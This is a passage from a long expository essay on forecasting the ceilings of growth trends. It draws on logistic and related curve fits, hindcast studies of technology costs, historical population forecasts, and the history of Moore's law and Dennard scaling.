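A forecaster can try to get round this by choosing whichever ceiling makes the transformed data straightest. Wagenvoort simulated this with 50 readings that ended when the trend was at 5% of its ceiling. The median estimate was only 40% of the true ceiling, and half of the estimates lay between 20% and 55%. The estimates stayed too low until the data covered 30 to 40% of the rise. Fitting the curve directly to the untransformed levels gave a better median, 70%, but far wider scatter, with the middle half running from 20% of the true ceiling to 20 times it. (The simulated noise was of a kind that suits the transform.)

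Since the error has a regular pattern, Wagenvoort tried to correct for it. His procedure estimates the growth rate and the noise from the data, simulates many artificial trends with those values, measures how far the fitted ceilings fall short of the true ones, and scales up the original estimate to match. With a noise level of 0.1 on the transformed scale, the median corrected estimate was about right even when the trend had reached only 5% of its ceiling. With a noise level of 0.2, the median was only 30 to 80% of the true value during the first 5% of the rise.

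Wagenvoort also applied the correction to solar power and forecast about 9 terawatts of capacity by 2030. But he estimates the noise in the solar data at 0.52, and he writes in his appendix that the correction is unsuited to noise levels around 0.5. He presents the forecast as an illustration, and it should be treated only as one.

The transform is much safer with finished cases, and it lets a forecaster compare the shapes of their slowdowns. In a chapter written with Joel Dyer, François Lafond and J. Doyne Farmer, Wagenvoort collected 1,362 historical series and kept 120 that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceilings. After rescaling, they lay close to a single curve, slightly less symmetric than the logistic:

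g = k (1 − (y/L)^(2/3))

As before, g is the current proportional growth rate and k the starting one. The inflection point comes at about 46% of the ceiling, between the 37% of the Gompertz curve and the 50% of the logistic. Solving for the position gives y/L = (1 − g/k)^(3/2), and the difference from the logistic is largest early on:

| Current growth as a share of the starting rate | Position, logistic | Position, common shape | Ceiling if the level is 10, logistic | Ceiling if the level is 10, common shape |
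|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3% | 100 | 316 |
| 80% | 20% | 9% | 50 | 112 |
| 50% | 50% | 35% | 20 | 28 |
| 10% | 90% | 85% | 11 | 12 |

For the trend that slowed from 30% to 24% a year, the common shape gives a ceiling about twice the logistic one, a small change compared with the Gompertz estimate of 470,000. The common shape is useful if the trend belongs with these 120 cases.

The common curve accounts for 93% of the variance in the rescaled data, but some of that agreement comes from the method. Each series has its own fitted ceiling, growth rate and midpoint, and almost any series that rises and levels off will look similar to the others after these three adjustments. Wagenvoort also removed 34 series, partly on his own judgement of their quality. He repeated the forecasting tests with them included and got similar results, so removing them probably did little harm. The common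 curve is still an average over technologies that levelled off, and a particular trend may slow earlier or later than the average.

### How much growth, and for how long

Finished cases can also show whether technologies that grow for longer end up larger. In *Future capacity growth of energy technologies*, Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2012) looked for this pattern in eight technologies: oil refineries, coal, gas, nuclear and wind power, jet aircraft, cars and compact fluorescent light bulbs. They measured each by the total capacity ever installed, in megawatts, in the region where it first spread. For wind power that was Denmark, and for jet aircraft they used Boeing's sales.

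To each series they fitted a logistic curve and took two numbers from it. The extent is the ceiling, and the duration, Δt, is the time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. Because the world's energy system was much larger in 2000 than in 1900, they divided each ceiling by the world's consumption of primary energy at the time of the inflection point. The result is an index that has no meaning in absolute terms but allows comparisons between technologies. Plotted against duration, the eight points lay near the curve

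extent = 25.7 e^(0.15 Δt)

On this curve, a technology that grows for ten years longer has a ceiling about 4.5 times as high. The fit explained 84% of the variation, which surprised Wilson and colleagues because light bulbs and nuclear reactors have little in common in cost, lifetime or regulation.

Wilson and colleagues used the historical relation between the extent and duration of growth to check scenarios of the future. They took both measures for six low-carbon technologies from eight 21st-century scenarios produced by MESSAGE, a model of the energy system. In nearly all cases, the technologies took longer to reach a given size than past ones had. Nuclear power had historically gone from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in 19 years worldwide, but it took more than 85 years in every scenario. To match the historical relation, its growth in the scenarios would have had to take half as long or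 reach a ceiling three orders of magnitude higher. A second model, REMIND, gave broadly similar results.

Wilson and colleagues treat this result cautiously. The gap was smaller when they compared the scenarios only with past power stations, of which they had three types. They also suspect that the models allow too little growth, because MESSAGE limits how fast any technology can expand, and limits that are sensible for a decade may be too strict for a century. Wagenvoort later compared his own forecasts with 1,837 scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. His median forecast for solar in 2050 is about ten times the typical scenario, which fits that suspicion. But his median forecast for wind is well below the typical scenario, so the pattern does not hold for every technology.

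To estimate the ceiling of a current trend from the relation, a forecaster needs the trend's duration, which is also unknown until growth ends. On a logistic curve, the duration can be calculated from the starting growth rate k as Δt = ln 81/k. A technology that starts at 30% a year would have a duration of about 15 years, and one that starts at 15% about 29 years. The relation then puts the slower technology's ceiling nine times as high. A higher ceiling for slower growth is plausible for railways or power stations, which take decades to build, but a modest error in the growth rate changes the forecast by a factor of several.

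The 84% makes the relation look more precise than it is, because it is the share of variance explained on a logarithmic scale. If the ceilings of past technologies had a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, the unexplained 16% of the variance would still leave a standard deviation of 0.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of four in either direction. Eight cases are also very few for estimating a curve, and Wilson and colleagues had to leave out solar power, which was still growing exponentially at the time.

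Kramer and Haigh proposed a simpler rule of the same kind in 2009, as a law for new energy technologies. Under this rule, a technology grows exponentially at about 26% a year for two decades, a hundredfold rise in all, until it supplies about 1% of the world's energy. Growth then becomes linear. Solar power seems to have broken this rule. By Wagenvoort's figures, it supplied about 2% of the world's useful energy (what is left after conversion losses) in 2024 and was still growing at roughly 30% a year. Kramer and Haigh may have measured the share differently, but their law, based on earlier energy technologies, did not account for a product that factories can make by the million.

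### Past ceilings as a prior

A forecaster can also treat the ceilings of finished cases as a sample and estimate where the next one is likely to fall. Because one ceiling may be in kilometres per hour and another in megawatts, the forecaster first has to express each as a multiple of the level at some recognisable stage, such as when growth had slowed by a fifth.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five finished cases ended at 3, 5, 8, 20 and 60 times the level at which their growth first slowed by a fifth. If all five had been perfect logistic curves, every multiple would have been 5, so the spread shows how much real cases can differ in the way they slow. The forecast then takes four steps:

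1. Take the logarithm of each multiple, because the multiples range over more than an order of magnitude.
2. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms. Here they are 2.38 and 1.19.
3. Convert back. The geometric mean is about 11, and one standard deviation either way gives a range of about 3 to 35.
4. Multiply by the level of the current trend when its growth had slowed by a fifth.

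If that level is 10, the central estimate of the ceiling is about 110, with a range of roughly 30 to 350. The forecaster can use this distribution as a Bayesian prior for the current trend and update it with other evidence. For example, engineers might independently estimate from the supply of materials that the ceiling is 50, give or take a factor of three. If both distributions are lognormal, the logarithm of the combined estimate is the average of the logarithms of the two estimates, each weighted by one over its variance. The combined estimate is about 70, with a range of 32 to 160.

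The second piece of evidence has to be separate from the first. The forecaster has already used the slowing by a fifth to decide which level to multiply, so adding a logistic fit that relies on it would count the same evidence twice.

The calculation assumes that the current trend is like another draw from the process that produced the five cases. Deciding which cases to include is the reference-class problem, and with so few cases, including or excluding one can change the forecast a lot. Removing the largest case lowers the geometric mean from 11 to 7 and the top of the range from 35 to 16. A forecaster who removes it as an outlier makes the forecast lower and more confident, but can't tell from the other four numbers whether removing it was right.

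The range of 3 to 35 is also too narrow as a forecast for a sixth case. It describes the scatter of the five cases around their mean, and five cases are too few to estimate either the mean or the scatter precisely. A standard correction for small samples widens the range to between 2.4 and 47, and a 90% range would run from 0.7 to 170. The forecaster has to cut off the part of the distribution below 1, because the trend has already reached that level, but there is no such limit at the top. Five cases are enough to show that the logistic multiple of 5 is unreliable, but the ceiling remains uncertain by a factor of more than 100.

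Wagenvoort used a cautious version of this method for his forecasts. He took the common shape and the priors for the growth rate and the noise from the 120 finished cases, but kept the prior for the ceiling wide. When he tried a narrower one, forecasts improved for technologies whose ceilings lay near its centre but got substantially worse for those that fitted it badly. Errors also fell when he set the prior according to how far along each technology was, but this would help only a forecaster who already has a fair idea of how far along the technology is.

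The wide prior makes the estimates for solar power wide too. Wagenvoort's 90% range for solar's present position is 0.3% to 14% of the ceiling, with a median of 2.2%, so the ceiling could be from about 7 to more than 300 times the current level. His median forecast for 2050 is about 80 petawatt-hours a year, roughly the useful energy the world consumes today, with a 90% range of 13 to 470. Wind power's growth has visibly begun to slow, and the range for its present position is much narrower, from 12% to 63% of the ceiling. Both forecasts use the same finished cases, so most of the difference comes from how much slowing each trend has already shown.

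### Testing the methods on old data

Researchers can test any of these methods by hindcasting. They pick a past date, make a forecast using only the data up to that date, and compare it with what happened. By repeating this for many dates and technologies, they can measure how large the errors usually are, which a good fit to the full history does not show.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for the costs of 62 technologies, among them chemicals, computer hardware and energy sources. The records covered between 10 and 39 years. For each possible starting date, they fitted six proposed laws to the earlier data only and forecast the cost in every later year on record. The two best known are

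Moore's law: cost = B e^(−mt)

Wright's law: cost = B x^(−w)

Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft, cost falls by a fixed percentage with every doubling of the total number of units ever produced. A third law uses only the current year's production. Two others combine these variables, and the last is Wright's law with a one-year delay.

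Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grew exponentially. If each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20% and production doubles every three years, then cost falls by 20% every three years, which is Moore's law. Such a test also favors Wright's law because it supplies the production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict. The law that combined time with total production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. A good fit followed by bad forecasts is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a flexible equation fits chance variation in the old data.

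Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, and were smallest for products such as beer, refined sugar and aluminium. They also grew steadily with the forecast horizon. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of more than a factor of five.

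J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond studied the size of such errors in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), with data on 53 technologies. They treated Moore's law as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and they allowed shocks in neighbouring years to be related. In the simplest case the shocks are independent, with standard deviation s. A forecaster who estimates the constant from m past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead then has an error with variance

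s² (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend, which grows with every year that the forecaster extends it. With ten past changes and a horizon of 20 years, the terms are 20 and 40, so error in the trend contributes twice as much to the variance as future shocks do. When Farmer and Lafond divided the errors in their hindcasts by the size their formula predicted, the results for different technologies and horizons followed roughly the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore attach a tested margin of error to this kind of extrapolation.

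Neither study tested forecasts of a ceiling, because none of these laws contains a limit. Under Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage each year forever. The good results show that many cost trends continued for a decade or more after the forecast date, but not that they will never stop. The studies could hardly have shown when the trends would stop, because few of the technologies had finished growing. Nagy and colleagues note that annual production seldom fell much in their data and that total production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case.

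In these studies, plain exponential extrapolation often works over about ten years, so forecasters who predict levelling-off should show that their method would have done better on the same kind of data. An exponential fall in cost is no evidence against a ceiling on adoption, because cost can keep falling after everyone who wants the product has bought it.

Wagenvoort ran the test that these studies leave open, on technologies whose ceilings are known. For 68 of the 120 there were enough early data to make a forecast when the technology stood at 5% of its eventual ceiling. He compared three curves by the natural logarithm of the ratio between forecast and outcome. Converted into factors, the median errors were:

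| Level forecast, as a share of the ceiling | Common shape | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The thesis describes forecasts from this stage as typically accurate to within a factor of two, apparently because it treats a logarithmic error of 1 as an error of 100%. An error of 1 in the natural logarithm is actually a factor of 2.7, so the median error was below a factor of two only for the nearest target. Even so, an error of a factor of 2.4 in forecasting the ceiling from a twentieth of its level is far smaller than the orders of magnitude by which logistic and Gompertz fits to the same early data can disagree.

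The common shape did slightly better than the logistic curve at every distance. Gompertz forecasts were good at short distances but systematically too low at longer ones. The other two curves had little such bias overall, but all three models gave forecast ranges that were too narrow. With the common shape, too many technologies ended up near or above the top of the range, so Wagenvoort widened the ranges, especially on the upper side. The adjustment hardly changed when he left out one technology at a time.

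The hindcast used some information from the years it was supposed to predict. Wagenvoort took the common shape, and the degree to which errors persist from one year to the next, from the complete histories of all 120 technologies. He expects the effect to be small because each technology is only one of 120, which seems reasonable. The selection of cases is harder to correct. Every technology in the test went on to approach a ceiling, but a forecaster looking at a trend in its early years cannot know whether it will do the same.

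## Population growth as a reference case

Populations are the oldest reference cases for growth curves, and people still cite them in arguments about technologies as recent as AI hardware. Some populations have completed their growth curves, while others only appeared to. A yeast culture can reach its ceiling within a day, but the U.S. population grew past the ceiling two scientists had calculated for it, and the world's population is still rising.

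### Yeast in a closed vessel

In 1913 T. Carlson published hourly measurements of a growing yeast culture. The University of Arizona's *Data Set for CHAPTER 2* reproduces them. The table shows every second reading, with the proportional growth rate since the previous reading.

| Hour | Amount of yeast | Growth rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 | |
| 2 | 29.0 | 55% |
| 4 | 71.1 | 45% |
| 6 | 174.6 | 45% |
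| 8 | 350.7 | 35% |
| 10 | 513.3 | 19% |
| 12 | 594.8 | 7% |
| 14 | 640.8 | 4% |
| 16 | 655.9 | 1% |
| 18 | 661.8 | 0.4% |

This growth curve is complete, with a ceiling only slightly above the last reading. The culture grew fastest around the eighth hour, when it was at 53% of its final level, so a logistic curve describes it well.

The early readings would still have misled a forecaster. The logistic curve through the readings at hours 0, 2 and 4 has a ceiling of about 180. The curve through the same culture's readings at hours 1, 3 and 5 (18.3, 47.2 and 119.1) has a ceiling of about 2,100.

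Yeast in a closed vessel stops growing because it runs out of nutrients or because toxic compounds build up, according to *A novel process-based model of microbial growth*. Both depend on what the experimenter put into the vessel. *“Ant” and “Grasshopper” Life-History Strategies in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* reports that yeast strains grew slowly but reached a large population in a medium with 15% glucose, while on limited glucose they grew faster but reached a smaller one. The maximum population therefore depends on both the yeast and the medium.

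### Verhulst's equation and the American census

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed the logistic equation for human populations in memoirs of 1838 and 1845. Shulman (1997), in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*, translates the central argument of the second. Verhulst expected a population p to grow exponentially until good land became hard to find. He called its size at that moment the normal population, b, and assumed that from then on the growth rate would fall in proportion to the excess over b:

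(1/p) dp/dt = l − n(p − b)

Here l is the rate of unrestrained growth, and n sets how strongly crowding slows it. Growth ends when p reaches b + l/n. Verhulst wrote that infinitely many hypotheses about the slowing were possible, and he chose the simplest.

In this version, a population still below b provides no information about its ceiling. If b is half the ceiling, Verhulst's equation has exactly the damping function that Sandberg and colleagues used to show that different ceilings can produce identical early data. Verhulst had this difficulty with the American censuses of 1790 to 1840, which showed a population that slightly more than doubled every 25 years, so he could use them only as an example of unrestrained growth. The British statistician Udny Yule, who reviewed this history in 1925, thought the lack of data was probably one reason other scientists forgot Verhulst's work.

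Pearl and Reed (1920), in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*, arrived at the same equation independently. They worked at Johns Hopkins University and had the censuses up to 1910. They assumed that growth in a limited area is proportional both to the existing population and to the area's unused capacity to support more people. They compared this to an autocatalytic reaction, in which the product of a chemical reaction speeds up the reaction itself. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, give the fitted curve as

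y = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32 e^(−0.0313 x))

where y is the population in millions and x is the number of years since 1780. The ceiling is 197.27 million. The inflection point comes when 67.32 e^(−0.0313 x) equals 1, which puts it in 1914, at 98.6 million people.

The curve passes exactly through the counts of 1790, 1850 and 1910, so those three readings determine all its parameters. Its ceiling is 2.1 times the 1910 count, and its inflection point comes four years after that count. Logistic fits drift to about these values when the data contain little information about the ceiling. But growth really had slowed, from about 3.0% a year between 1790 and 1820 to 1.9% a year between 1900 and 1910. The estimate was not especially fragile either. If the 1910 count had been 3% lower or higher, the ceiling would have been 181 or 216 million.

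The later censuses, from Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*, allow a comparison over ninety years. The table also includes a second curve, which Pearl and colleagues fitted in 1940. All figures are in millions.

| Year | Census | 1920 curve | Error | 1940 curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 105.7 | 107.4 | +2% | |
| 1930 | 122.8 | 122.4 | −0.3% | |
| 1940 | 131.7 | 136.3 | +4% | |
| 1950 | 151.3 | 148.7 | −2% | 143.8 |
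| 1960 | 179.3 | 159.2 | −11% | 153.0 |
| 1970 | 203.2 | 167.9 | −17% | 160.4 |
| 2000 | 281.4 | 184.7 | −34% | 174.3 |

For forty years after the last of its data, the first curve stayed within 4% of the actual population. Few of the technology forecasts in the hindcasts did as well. The population then rose above the curve and passed its ceiling of 197 million between the 1960 and 1970 censuses, in about 1967 if growth was even over the decade. By 2000 it was 43% above the ceiling.

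Pearl and colleagues fitted the second curve in response to the low count of 1940. They added the three new censuses and got a ceiling of 184 million. The new curve fit the sixteen counts more closely, with a typical deviation of 0.9 million instead of 1.4 million, but each of its forecasts was less accurate than the old curve's. Pearl and colleagues had declined to say which curve would do better and hoped to settle the question in 1950.

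Baker and Bradshaw drew a stronger conclusion from the same slowdown. In *The Outlook for Population*, they wrote in the mid-1930s that yearly growth had dropped from 1.8 million to 800,000 in a decade and that a stationary population was "approaching rapidly". Growth of 800,000 was about 0.6% of the population. On a logistic curve with Pearl and Reed's starting rate, 0.6% growth would mean the population had reached 80% of a ceiling of about 159 million. The census count was 151 million in 1950 and 179 million in 1960.

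### Why the American ceiling moved

The immediate cause was that people married earlier and had more children. In August 1960 the economist Joseph Davis told the American Statistical Association that the coming census would be far above the curve. In *Implications of Prospective United States Population Growth in the 1960s*, he calls the curve's future course "wholly unbelievable". By his figures, 51% of women aged 20 to 24 were married in 1940 and 70% in 1959. Births had also risen, and the official forecasters were surprised that they stayed high throughout the 1950s.

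Migration is the other common explanation. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* attributes the excess over the curve to the United States being an open system. This can explain only a small part of the early excess. Thompson, in *The Demographic and Economic Implications of Larger Immigration*, cites a calculation that 100,000 net immigrants a year from 1945 to 1970 would add about 3 million people by 1970. The 1970 census count was 35 million above the curve, so even three times as many immigrants would account for only about a quarter of the difference. Immigration may account for a larger share of the excess in later figures.

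Pearl and Reed described settlers in a thinly populated country urging friends to follow them, and they expected this influence to weaken as the country filled up. But their equation has no separate term for migration, births or farm yields. It uses one constant for all the influences on growth and another for everything that limits the number of people. If farmers learn to grow more food on the same land, the ceiling rises, but the fitted curve keeps the old value. In the American case, food was probably not the relevant limit, because the growth rate slumped in the 1930s and recovered in the 1940s in step with marriages and births.

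Pearl and colleagues could reply that they had always said a population would stay on its curve only without a "serious or cataclysmic alteration" of the conditions of its growth, and that they counted economic and social conditions among these. Some exception is fair, since no forecast can hold under every change in its conditions. But if earlier marriage counts as such an alteration, hardly any result could contradict the theory. The economist A. B. Wolfe had already raised cultural influences on growth and the misuse of analogy in his 1927 critique of Pearl's work, *Is There a Biological Law of Human Population Growth?*.

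Some human populations levelled off for a long time before they grew again. Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel (1996), in *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model*, describe the population of England since 1541 as the sum of two logistic curves. The first levels off at 5 million, which they take to be the limit under medieval technology, and the second adds 48 million in the industrial era. Japan levelled off at about 33 million while it was largely closed to Western technology, and after it opened in the 1860s a second curve added 103 million. A forecaster in eighteenth-century Japan would have had good reason to treat 33 million as an observed limit.

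Marchetti and colleagues attribute the difference between human and animal population growth to the size of the niche, meaning the resources a population can reach. For most animals the niche is constant, so one logistic curve fits. People keep inventing ways to reach more resources, and each invention can start a new curve. Bacteria do the same on a small scale when they evolve an enzyme for a part of the broth they could not digest before.

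The explanation is persuasive about the past but gives no forecast, because nobody knows when the next invention will come. With enough curves, one can also match almost any history. Marchetti and colleagues tried the method on the United States, got a limit of about 390 million around 2100, and called the exercise "acrobatic". A single curve that Texas A&M University fitted to the censuses up to 2000 has a ceiling of 443 million, but it puts the 1790 population at almost twice the true figure.

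### World population

Pearl also forecast the population of the whole world, where migration is not a complication. Time's *Flattened Population* describes his logistic curve, which starts from about 450 million people in the seventeenth century and levels off at 2.6 billion. The world had 2.1 billion people when the article appeared, and Pearl expected the remaining growth to take about 160 years. By 1980 the population was 4.45 billion.

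A single logistic curve was a poor choice for this history. Yule had warned in 1925 that a population whose percentage growth keeps rising cannot be following a logistic curve. The world's population growth rate rose for centuries, peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year, and is now below 1%. *Global population* plots the growth rate against the size of the population, finds one straight line before about 1970 and another after, and concludes that the logistic equation cannot reliably describe the whole history.

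Other forecasters made the opposite mistake and extended the acceleration. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The exponent is almost 1, so the proportional growth rate is roughly N divided by 179 billion and rises with the population. Von Foerster's reason was that people can communicate and so cooperate against nature, which makes a larger population better at growing. The denominator reaches zero on 13 November 2026, when the formula gives an infinite population.

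For two decades the formula did better than more cautious forecasts. It gives 4.0 billion people for 1980, which is too low, but Marchetti and colleagues point out that the highest United Nations estimate in 1951 was only 3.6 billion. For 2020 the formula gives about 27 billion people, more than three times the actual number, and a growth rate of 14% a year. *Footprints to singularity* objects that a hyperbola fits the historical data but lacks a physical rationale. The good fit over two thousand years didn't make the forecast reliable, because nothing in those years resembled what happened after 1970.

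Growth has slowed since then but has not ended, so world population is not a completed case. In 2024 the United Nations projected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and put the probability of a peak before 2100 at 80%. Ten years earlier it had put that probability at about 30%. Other models give peak dates that differ by half a century. *Footprints to singularity*, from 2021, predicts a peak within ten years.

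The United Nations' projected peak of 10.3 billion people is close to the limit of a logistic curve, but this does not show that population growth is logistic. The yearly increase was largest around 1990, when there were about 5.3 billion people, and a logistic curve with its inflection point there would level off at twice that number, 10.6 billion. The United Nations does not assume a ceiling. It projects births, deaths and migration by age group, and the total stops rising when births no longer exceed deaths. In its central projection the population then begins to shrink, so it does not settle at 10.3 billion.

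The slowdown also has a different cause from that in a yeast culture. If people were running short of food or space, we would expect death rates to rise. Instead they fell, and the average number of children per woman dropped from about five in the 1960s to 2.3 in 2024. The places with the least food don't have the lowest averages. Marchetti and colleagues give an average of 1.4 children for European women in the 1990s, below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep the population constant.

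A fixed resource can still affect growth through people's decisions. Before the French Revolution the eldest child inherited all the land, and afterwards the law required an equal division. According to Marchetti and colleagues, French families responded by having fewer children, often a single son, to keep the farm whole. The shortage of land mattered, but the number of children families wanted changed with the law, while the amount of land stayed the same. The slowing of world population is therefore weak evidence for a resource limit at 10 billion or any other number. Nor does it rule out such a limit, since growth may end long before the population reaches it.

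### What carries over to technology

The best argument for comparing technology adoption to population growth is that the mechanism is often the same. New yeast cells come from existing cells, just as new users of a technology often come from contact with existing users. Human populations have a further advantage over yeast in a flask, because their records show how inventions raise the limit on growth.

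One can test the comparison by using Carlson's yeast to forecast the American population from the censuses up to 1910. Between 1900 and 1910, the population grew at 64% of its starting rate. The yeast had slowed to 63% between the sixth and eighth hours, when it was at about 37% of its final level. If the United States, with 84 million people in the middle of that decade, was also at 37% of its ceiling, the ceiling was about 224 million. This is close to Pearl and Reed's 197 million, even though yeast does not resemble a human population.

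The shape of slowing growth does carry over, at least between these two cases. It was also useful, since the logistic curve gave good forecasts until the country reached three-quarters of its supposed ceiling. But the yeast comparison fails in the same way as the fitted curve, because the population had passed 224 million by the 1980 census. The yeast's growth slowed in a vessel to which nobody added more sugar, and the comparison assumes that the conditions behind the current trend will also stay the same to the end.

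The size of a ceiling doesn't carry over from populations to technologies, because it depends on the particular population and its circumstances. Even one strain of yeast has different ceilings in different media. A forecaster would have to find what limits the technology, as sugar limits yeast in a flask, and then ask whether anyone can raise that limit. If no one can, as with a share that cannot exceed 100%, the yeast culture is a reasonable guide to how growth will slow. If engineers and investors are working to raise the limit, the human cases are a closer match.

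England's population grew to about ten times its earlier plateau and Japan's to about four times, while the United States in 2000 was at 1.4 times its calculated ceiling. These three cases are well known because growth resumed or never stopped, so they can't show how often a plateau lasts. A forecaster has reason to allow for a much higher ceiling than the fitted one, but can't estimate its probability from these cases.

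## Transistor counts and Moore's law as a reference case

Moore's law is probably the best-known growth trend in technology, and people still disagree about whether it has ended. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The number of transistors in the largest processors still doubles about every two years, while clock speeds have hardly risen since 2004. A forecaster who wants to use Moore's law as a completed case therefore has to choose a measure.

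A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between two others. A chip is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wiring between them, and engineers call the bare silicon a die. A processor computes by switching its transistors in step with a clock signal, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second.

### Moore's two forecasts

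Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he made his first forecast. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the package over more of them, but it also makes a defect more likely to ruin the whole chip. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip, and that number had been doubling every year. Moore expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years, which would mean 65,000 components in 1975.

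Moore drew his line through only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. His forecast still held up well. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings over the decade instead of the ten he predicted, so he was too high by a factor of two after growth of about 500-fold.

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) counted the components on the most complex chips for sale, a slightly different measure from the one he had used ten years earlier. This count had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959, and he split the growth into three factors. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. The remaining factor of 100 came from what he called cleverness, meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface on wiring and on isolating components from each other.

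Moore saw no reason for chips to stop growing or lines to stop getting finer soon. But the best designs had almost no empty space left, and he thought cleverer design could multiply the count by another factor of four at most. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade. Larger chips and finer lines had produced 9.3 of the 16 doublings since 1959, so without cleverer design the count would have doubled every 1.7 years.

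This forecast was also good. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) found doubling times of 14 months in the early years and 25 months after that. Moore added up the growth rates of several technologies and asked which would run out, much as Ge and colleagues did for AI systems. He had the advantage of being able to look at a chip and see how much space was left to save.

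### More transistors without smaller ones

*Neuromorphic engineering* puts the growth in transistors per chip at almost 90-million-fold, from 2,300 on an early microprocessor to 200 billion on a modern GPU (a graphics processor, the main type of chip for AI). If we date the two chips to 1971 and 2024, the count doubled every two years on average.

Part of the increase in transistors per chip came from larger chips. Burg and Ausubel found that chip area doubled every 8.3 years, so transistor density, the number per square millimetre, grew more slowly than the number per chip. Density doubled every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months afterwards. In the later period, larger chips accounted for about a quarter of the growth in transistor counts.

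A single die can't keep growing, because the machines that print the circuits can expose only about 858 square millimetres at a time. Manufacturers now get round this limit by connecting several dies in one package. Nvidia's H100 GPU, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on one die close to the maximum size. The B200 of 2024 has 208 billion on two dies, and the Rubin GPU of 2026 has 336 billion, also on two. The number of transistors per GPU has doubled every 23 months, in line with Moore's law, but one of the roughly two doublings came from adding the second die. The number per die rose from 80 billion to about 168 billion in four years, so if the dies are all about the same size, density is doubling only every 45 months.

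Moore had already suggested in 1965 that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller circuits in separate packages. The company Cerebras went to the opposite extreme with a chip that takes up most of a silicon wafer. Burg and Ausubel report that it is 56 times the size of the largest GPU and has 1.2 trillion transistors. That is about 21 billion transistors per GPU-sized area, as many as the largest GPU of the time had, so Cerebras increased the count more than fiftyfold without making the transistors any smaller.

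Stacking also complicates the measure of density. An essay on AI hardware in Asterisk magazine reports that two-layer processors, on sale since 2021, can raise density by 40%, and that memory makers add 30 to 50% more layers with each release. The number of transistors per square millimetre of package can therefore keep rising after transistors stop shrinking, as long as heat can escape from the lower layers.

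### Dennard scaling and the end of faster clocks

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy per switch, and in theory a chip full of them would run no hotter. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, set out the rules for this, which engineers call Dennard scaling. Suppose a new generation of chips reduces every length in the transistor, and every voltage, to 0.7 of its old value:

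1. Each transistor takes up 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, of its old area, so twice as many fit on the chip.
2. Its capacitance, the charge it needs per volt, falls to 0.7.
3. It switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run 1.4 times as fast.
4. The energy for each switch is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7², or 0.34.
5. Power is energy per switch times switches per second. Each transistor therefore uses 0.34 × 1.4, or about half, of its old power.
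6. Twice as many transistors at half the power each produce the same heat per square millimetre as before.

The fourth step depends on the voltage, which could not keep falling. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explained why in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005). A transistor turns on when its gate voltage reaches a threshold. Below the threshold it still leaks a little current, and this leakage grows exponentially as engineers lower the threshold. The rate of growth depends on the random thermal motion of electrons, which is the same in small and large transistors. At some point, the leakage wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves. Once the threshold is fixed, lowering the supply voltage mainly makes the transistor slower.

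*The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* describes how supply voltage fell from 5 volts in the early 1990s to 1.2 volts around 2005. It barely changed after that. With a fixed voltage, the energy per switch falls only to 0.7 of its previous value in each generation. If engineers still double the number of transistors in the same area and run them 1.4 times as fast, the heat per square millimetre doubles. Even at the same clock speed, it rises by 40%.

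Designers had already used up the chips' margin for extra heat. According to Horowitz and colleagues, clock speeds had been doubling with each generation, while smaller transistors provided only a factor of 1.4. Designers got the rest of the increase largely by dividing the work into shorter steps. The heat per unit of area rose 30-fold between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s, although the voltage was falling for much of that time.

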